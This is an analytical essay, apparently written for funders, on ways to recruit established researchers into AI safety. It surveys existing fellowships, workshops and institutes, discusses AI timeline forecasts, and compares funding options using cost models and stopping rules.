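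A clearer sign of the Berkeley program's influence came too late for a two-year review. *Local Hams in La Jolla*, a 2018 blog post, describes a spring school in San Diego attended by many computer science and physics students, and explains the problem that Kitaev had shown to be hard almost 20 years earlier. Nobody can say how many of those students would have learned about the problem without the program.

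A lack of papers after two years is therefore not enough reason to give up on an agenda, particularly if participants had to learn a new discipline first. A more worrying sign is that no student has taken up any of the problems and nobody has disputed the list. The organizers should then ask participants what they worked on instead, and why, before inviting the same people back.

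## Designing a convening for AI safety

AI safety already has workshops, fellowships and shared offices, and in 2026 it gained a large research institute. Most of these serve people already in the field or early in their careers. An established statistician has few places to try the subject for a semester alongside others doing the same.

### What exists in late 2026

The broadest attempt to attract outsiders is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. *Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what people intend. AISI launched the fund in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60. OpenAI, Microsoft and other partners helped bring the fund to £27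 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million each, and AISI can also provide computing and a researcher to discuss ideas with.

Several winners were already well known for other work. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way to train AI models that should give more predictable results. So some established outsiders will work on safety if somebody pays for it. We don't yet know how many will continue when the grants end, or how many would have started without them.

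AISI also held an invitation-only conference in London on 29–31 October 2025. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), a post on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, invited experts in software verification and in areas of theory such as computational complexity, "including people who have not worked in the space before". The post is evidence of whom AISI wanted, but not of who came or changed field.

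In February 2026 AISI planned to open a second round of grants that summer. It later said on its website that a similar program was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues from the alignment team have since left to found a new institute. Their departure may not be the reason for the change of plan, but a program for newcomers depends on a few experienced people who can leave.

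The Simons Institute has held a workshop on AI safety, but it lasted only a week (14–18 April 2025), during a longer program on language models. IVADO, a Montreal AI consortium, sponsored 32 professors and students from Canada. Its *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists Umesh Vazirani, who had chaired MSRI's quantum computing program in 2002, among the four organizers. Its *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) describes talks on adapting methods from cryptography to AI safety, and an interruption by members of the public who wanted all AI development to stop. It consists mostly of participants' impressions, so a funder can't use it to judge whether any cryptographer kept working on AI safety afterward.

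FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs even shorter meetings. More than 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. More than 200 people, including policymakers and industry experts, attended the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* on 2–3 March.

The fellowships last longer, but they are mainly for junior researchers. MATS says its 12-week program is for ["emerging researchers"]. Its largest cohort, *Summer 2026*, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If every mentor counts as senior, 45 percent of the participants were senior, but the mentors presumably gave the program only part of their week. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field.

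Of the 123 MATS alumni who answered a survey, 32 credited the program with better skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS warns in its analysis that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The references are still useful, because employers in the field trust little else.

Constellation, a shared research center in Berkeley with more than 300 visitors a week, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80 percent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. One of them, Aryan Bhatt, joined the nonprofit Redwood Research, runs a team there and has become an Astra mentor. His career shows that a fellow can progress from junior to senior, but Constellation chose his example to advertise the program, so it may not be typical.

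| Convening | Dates | Size | Share who are senior | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI conference | 29–31 October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Simons Institute and IVADO workshop | 14–18 April 2025 | 32 from Canada, plus others | Not stated | Recorded talks; participants' impressions |
| FAR.AI, London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | Not stated | Talks and discussions |
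| MATS | June to August 2026 | 120 fellows, 100 mentors | At most 45 percent | 75 percent of earlier alumni work in the field |
| Astra | Five months from January 2026 | About 45 mentors listed | Not stated | Over 80 percent of the first cohort work in the field |

Experienced people have a few options for longer stays. Constellation offers visits of three to six months, but these are for people who already work on AI safety full-time. *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, from Constellation, describes a year-long salaried residency for experienced researchers, but Constellation's current list of programs doesn't include it.

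Among standing institutes, AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Resolution, the new nonprofit that Irving co-founded, is based mainly in Berkeley and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million from this large philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

Resolution's other founders came from AISI and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that MATS lists as co-founded by its fellows. Timaeus had hired Daniel Murfet away from a tenured post in pure mathematics, so a short fellowship led to a small organization that brought a senior mathematician into the field. But most of Resolution's founding team already worked in AI safety, so the new institute added few senior researchers to the field.

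### Where the quantum precedent fails

Quantum computing and AI safety share some theory. In one safety proposal, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Complexity theorists are good people to invite because they have long studied how a weak checker can verify a powerful machine's claims, so they could start contributing fairly quickly.

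Much other safety work needs computing power. Constellation allows about $15,000 a month in computing for each Astra fellow who runs experiments. That is nearly twice the $8,300 per researcher-month that the Simons Institute's founding budget allowed for all expenses. MATS offered each fellow $12,000 for computing in summer 2026 and now offers $24,000. Theorists need computing too if they use AI to look for proofs, as Resolution intends to.

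Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their newest models from outsiders who lack good security, and gives this as a reason for being large. A visiting program in an open university building would struggle to provide such security, so its organizers should choose problems that participants can study with public models.

Confidentiality also limits what people can discuss. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop* was off the record by default, whereas KITP and the Simons Institute put many talks online. Company researchers can still do a good deal in public. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Boaz Barak among OpenAI's safety staff and Ethan Perez among Anthropic's, and both gave talks at the Berkeley workshop. Three of Astra's 11 mentors for experimental work were at those two companies and took part through their employers' own fellowships. A company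 seems much less likely to send such people away for a semester.

AI also changes faster than quantum computing did. In 1996 nobody had a large quantum computer, so no new machine could make the threshold theorem out of date. AI companies keep changing how they train their models, and theory may not keep up. Resolution acknowledges that mathematical guarantees exist for some learning algorithms but not for the neural networks behind today's AI. It also acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build their largest models. A program for theorists therefore needs some participants who train models and can explain early which assumptions are unrealistic.

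### How much time is left

Quantum computing could afford to wait 27 months for its first semester program, but AI safety may not have that long.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which grew out of Astra.

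*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because AI could replace AI researchers years before it can do every job. Patel also asked both sides how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said more than 50 percent.

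Others fall between them or close to Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Irving thinks superintelligence could come in two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. These forecasts also change quickly. In August Kokotajlo gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and earlier this year Patel expected a much later date. A funder shouldn't base the whole plan on one forecast, because the forecaster may revise it before the program starts.

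The options differ greatly in how soon they could begin:

| Option | Earliest start for a funder who acts in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More juniors in existing groups | Early 2027 | The supervisors are already there |
| Program in rented space | Fall 2027 | Professors have to arrange leave |
| Semester at the Simons Institute | Probably fall 2028 | The deadline for fall 2027 has passed |
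| New institute | First staff in 2027, dozens by 2029 | Senior researchers are hard to hire |

The date for the Simons Institute assumes that next year's call follows the timetable Kannan announced for 2026. Organizations that run their own programs move faster. MATS closed applications on 6 September for a program that starts on 19 January, and Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) lists alignment courses that began five to seven weeks after the deadline. Iliad, which recruits mathematicians, can start so soon because its courses last three or four weeks and many applicants are presumably free to travel.

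Hiring now takes longer than securing funding. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, but its founders expect to need two years to hire everyone.

Suppose that human-led safety research matters only until AI surpasses every human expert. By Erdil's figure, a senior who is ready at the start of 2029 has an 80 percent chance of arriving in time. By Kokotajlo's, the chance is below 50 percent. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo should therefore value that senior at no more than

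0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 63 percent

of what someone who agrees with Erdil would pay. This is a real discount, but not a reason to abandon everything that takes two years. Experienced people may also remain useful for longer. Somebody has to judge whether alignment research done by AI is any good, and Resolution plans to rely on human judgment for exactly this.

Short timelines most weaken the case for slow training programs and endowments. An endowment that pays out 4 percent a year spends about 12 percent of its money in three years. If those years are likely to be decisive, the funder should spend the principal.

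### A form for each kind of shortage

If capable senior researchers work in other fields, a temporary program is the best way to reach them, because they can try the subject without resigning. The variety of applicants to the Alignment Project makes this kind of shortage more plausible than employers' complaints alone did. A grant winner at Yale may have no colleague nearby who knows the field, and AISI can lend only a limited number of its own researchers. AISI has a list of the winners, and inviting ten of them to work in one building for a few months would cost little compared with the £27 million already promised.

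It would be hard to justify a new institute just to connect senior researchers who already work on AI safety but are scattered across institutions. FAR.AI's workshops introduce people, and Constellation gives them somewhere to work for several months. A funder could also pay for return visits and for junior researchers to spend time with a supervisor elsewhere.

The case for a standing institute is strongest when the missing senior researchers are at AI companies or when the work needs years of close contact. An institute can offer secure jobs, expensive computing and freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Resolution's founders say they "might need to yell" about such findings.

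They also argue that their research areas depend on one another. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy for two AI systems in a debate, but the proof helps only if training leads the systems to that strategy, which is a question for specialists in how neural networks learn. Groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so six times in three years, while colleagues in one building can talk every day. They were raising money and hiring when they made this argument, but it fits the finding from Paris that close contact seems to produce the best joint papers.

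A second institute of the same kind would be a weaker investment. It would compete with Resolution for the same few people, and Resolution has already warned that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. Resolution has no plans to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, so an institute that trained them would fill a gap, provided it could find supervisors who weren't already training other people.

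If the senior researchers don't exist yet, a funder may do better to pay existing groups to take more juniors and hire research managers to help supervise them than to set up a program or an institute. This can start within weeks, and nobody has to find a director. Evidently, quite a few people would supervise someone if asked. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part, with 98 fellows. By the next summer there were 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. However, some of the rejected mentors may not have been good enough, and agreeing to 12 weeks is easier than agreeing to five years.

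### What $20 million might buy

A worked comparison makes the choice more concrete. Suppose a funder has $20 million for 2027 to 2031. The rates of success below are invented. As before, training takes five years and one junior in five becomes senior, so each *junior-year* (one junior supervised for one year) eventually adds 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 of a senior:

seniors gained = converts + net junior-years × 0.04

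A senior costs $400,000 a year, including benefits, computing and administration, and a junior costs $200,000, so a senior with three juniors costs $1 million. This is cheap for experimental work, since an Astra fellow's stipend and computing alone come to $281,000 a year.

The first option is five semesters at existing hosts, starting in fall 2028. Each has 30 residents, made up of 10 established outsiders, 12 seniors from AI safety and 8 research fellows. The host's costs are $2 million, somewhat above the Simons Institute's original $1.5 million. Computing at Astra's rate adds

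30 × 4 × $15,000 = $1.8 million

and a reunion brings the total to $4 million. One outsider in ten converts, which makes five. The fellows receive 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 months of supervision, or 13 junior-years. Since the Simons Institute held only four quantum computing programs from 2014 to 2024, the funder would probably need two or three hosts.

A small institute could instead employ four permanent seniors, each with three juniors, from 2028 to 2031. That costs $16 million and leaves a year's expenses in reserve. One of the seniors is new to AI safety. The other three each leave a group in the field where they supervised three juniors. The institute provides 48 junior-years, but the old groups lose 36, so the net gain is 12.

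The third option is one program, followed by posts for visitors who want to stay. The program runs in rented space in fall 2027, also for $4 million. Because posts are available, three of the ten outsiders stay instead of one. Their teams cost $12 million from 2028 to 2031. Another $1 million pays for other visitors to come back, and $3 million is kept in reserve. This option provides almost 3 junior-years during the program and 36 in the teams.

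Finally, the funder could add one junior researcher to each of 20 senior researchers' existing groups for five years. That would cost $20 million and provide 100 junior researcher-years.

| Option | Converts | Net junior-years | Seniors gained in the end | New seniors at work by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five semesters | 5 | 13 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Small institute | 1 | 12 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One program, then posts | 3 | 39 | 4.5 | 3 |
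| More juniors in existing groups | 0 | 100 | 4.0 | 0 |

The semesters add the most seniors in the end, but the first arrives only in 2029. They also leave converts to find their own money for research and students, so some may drift back to their old fields. Changing one assumption at a time produces a different winner almost every time:

| Assumption changed | Five semesters | Small institute | Program, then posts | Existing groups |
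|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **5.5** | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Without a post, 1 outsider in 20 converts | 3.0 | 1.5 | **4.5** | 4.0 |
| All four institute seniors are new to the field | 5.5 | **5.9** | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Half of all converts would have come anyway | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | **4.0** |
| A fourth junior cuts the share who become senior from 20 to 15 percent | **5.5** | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The institute's ranking depends almost entirely on where it finds its senior researchers. If they come from other fields, or from company jobs where they supervised nobody, the institute moves from last place to first. But hiring from companies would cost more, and at $800,000 for each senior researcher, the budget would pay for fewer than three.

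One program followed by posts seems the best choice under this much uncertainty. It never scores below 3.0 in the table, and it gets seniors working soonest. Before paying for any posts, the funder also learns how many visitors want to stay. If only one wanted to stay, about $10 million would be left, enough for 50 junior-years in existing groups.

If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, none of the options would do much. Only funding for existing groups would have an effect that year, and by then AI may do much of the work that new junior researchers could contribute. A funder who is confident of that forecast should try to get more of current senior researchers' time, for example by paying for research managers and computing, or by persuading people who are about to leave to stay.

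### What to decide, measure and stop

The order of decisions follows from what the funder can learn cheaply.

1. From January to March 2027, survey the field's seniors about their spare supervision capacity. Fund extra juniors immediately wherever a good supervisor has room.
2. By the end of March, approach about 30 established outsiders, starting with winners of Alignment Project grants and people whose methods already fit. Go ahead with a program in the fall only if ten agree to stay for at least two months, all at the same time.
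3. In January 2028, offer posts to visitors who have started work they want to continue. Place them in university departments or existing groups where possible, so they don't depend on a new organization.
4. At the end of 2028, consider an institute only if several converts want to work together and no existing group can take them. Apply for a semester at a host institute if the first program succeeded but many good candidates couldn't come.

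The organizers have to start measuring with the applications, because nobody can reconstruct later what people were planning to do. They should ask all applicants how much of their research time goes to AI safety, whom they supervise and whether they expect to move into the field anyway. They should ask everyone the same questions one and two years later, including applicants they narrowly rejected and people who accepted but had to cancel. MATS could already make such a comparison by following applicants just above and just below the cutoff, since about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026 and mentors ranked the finalists.

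Mentors could fill in the structured evaluation of fellows that employers suggested to MATS Research, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Some of those employers thought four weeks was enough to judge whether to hire someone. Evaluating fellows after one month and again at the end would show whether the early judgment was right. The organizers should also record how many days each senior was present, how much computing people used, and what happened to the juniors whom visiting or newly hired seniors left behind.

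The funder should write down the conditions for stopping before the program begins. If fewer than ten suitable outsiders agree to come, the program should not go ahead with people from inside the field in their place. If fewer than two of the ten outsiders spend at least half of their research time on AI safety a year later, the funder should not repeat the program.

With only ten people, that second rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. If the true rate is three in ten, chance alone would leave fewer than two converts about 15 percent of the time:

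0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.15

If the true rate is one in ten, two or more visitors would still stay about 26 percent of the time, so the funder should look at what the visitors did as well as how many stayed. The funder has reason to offer better posts if nine people went home because they had no money to continue, and reason to stop if they found the problems uninteresting or too vague to work on.

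Even if everyone enjoys the program, funders should also stop paying for it if narrowly rejected applicants enter the field as often as participants do. They should also stop if most of the new posts go to people who were already supervising juniors in AI safety and nobody takes over supervising those juniors.
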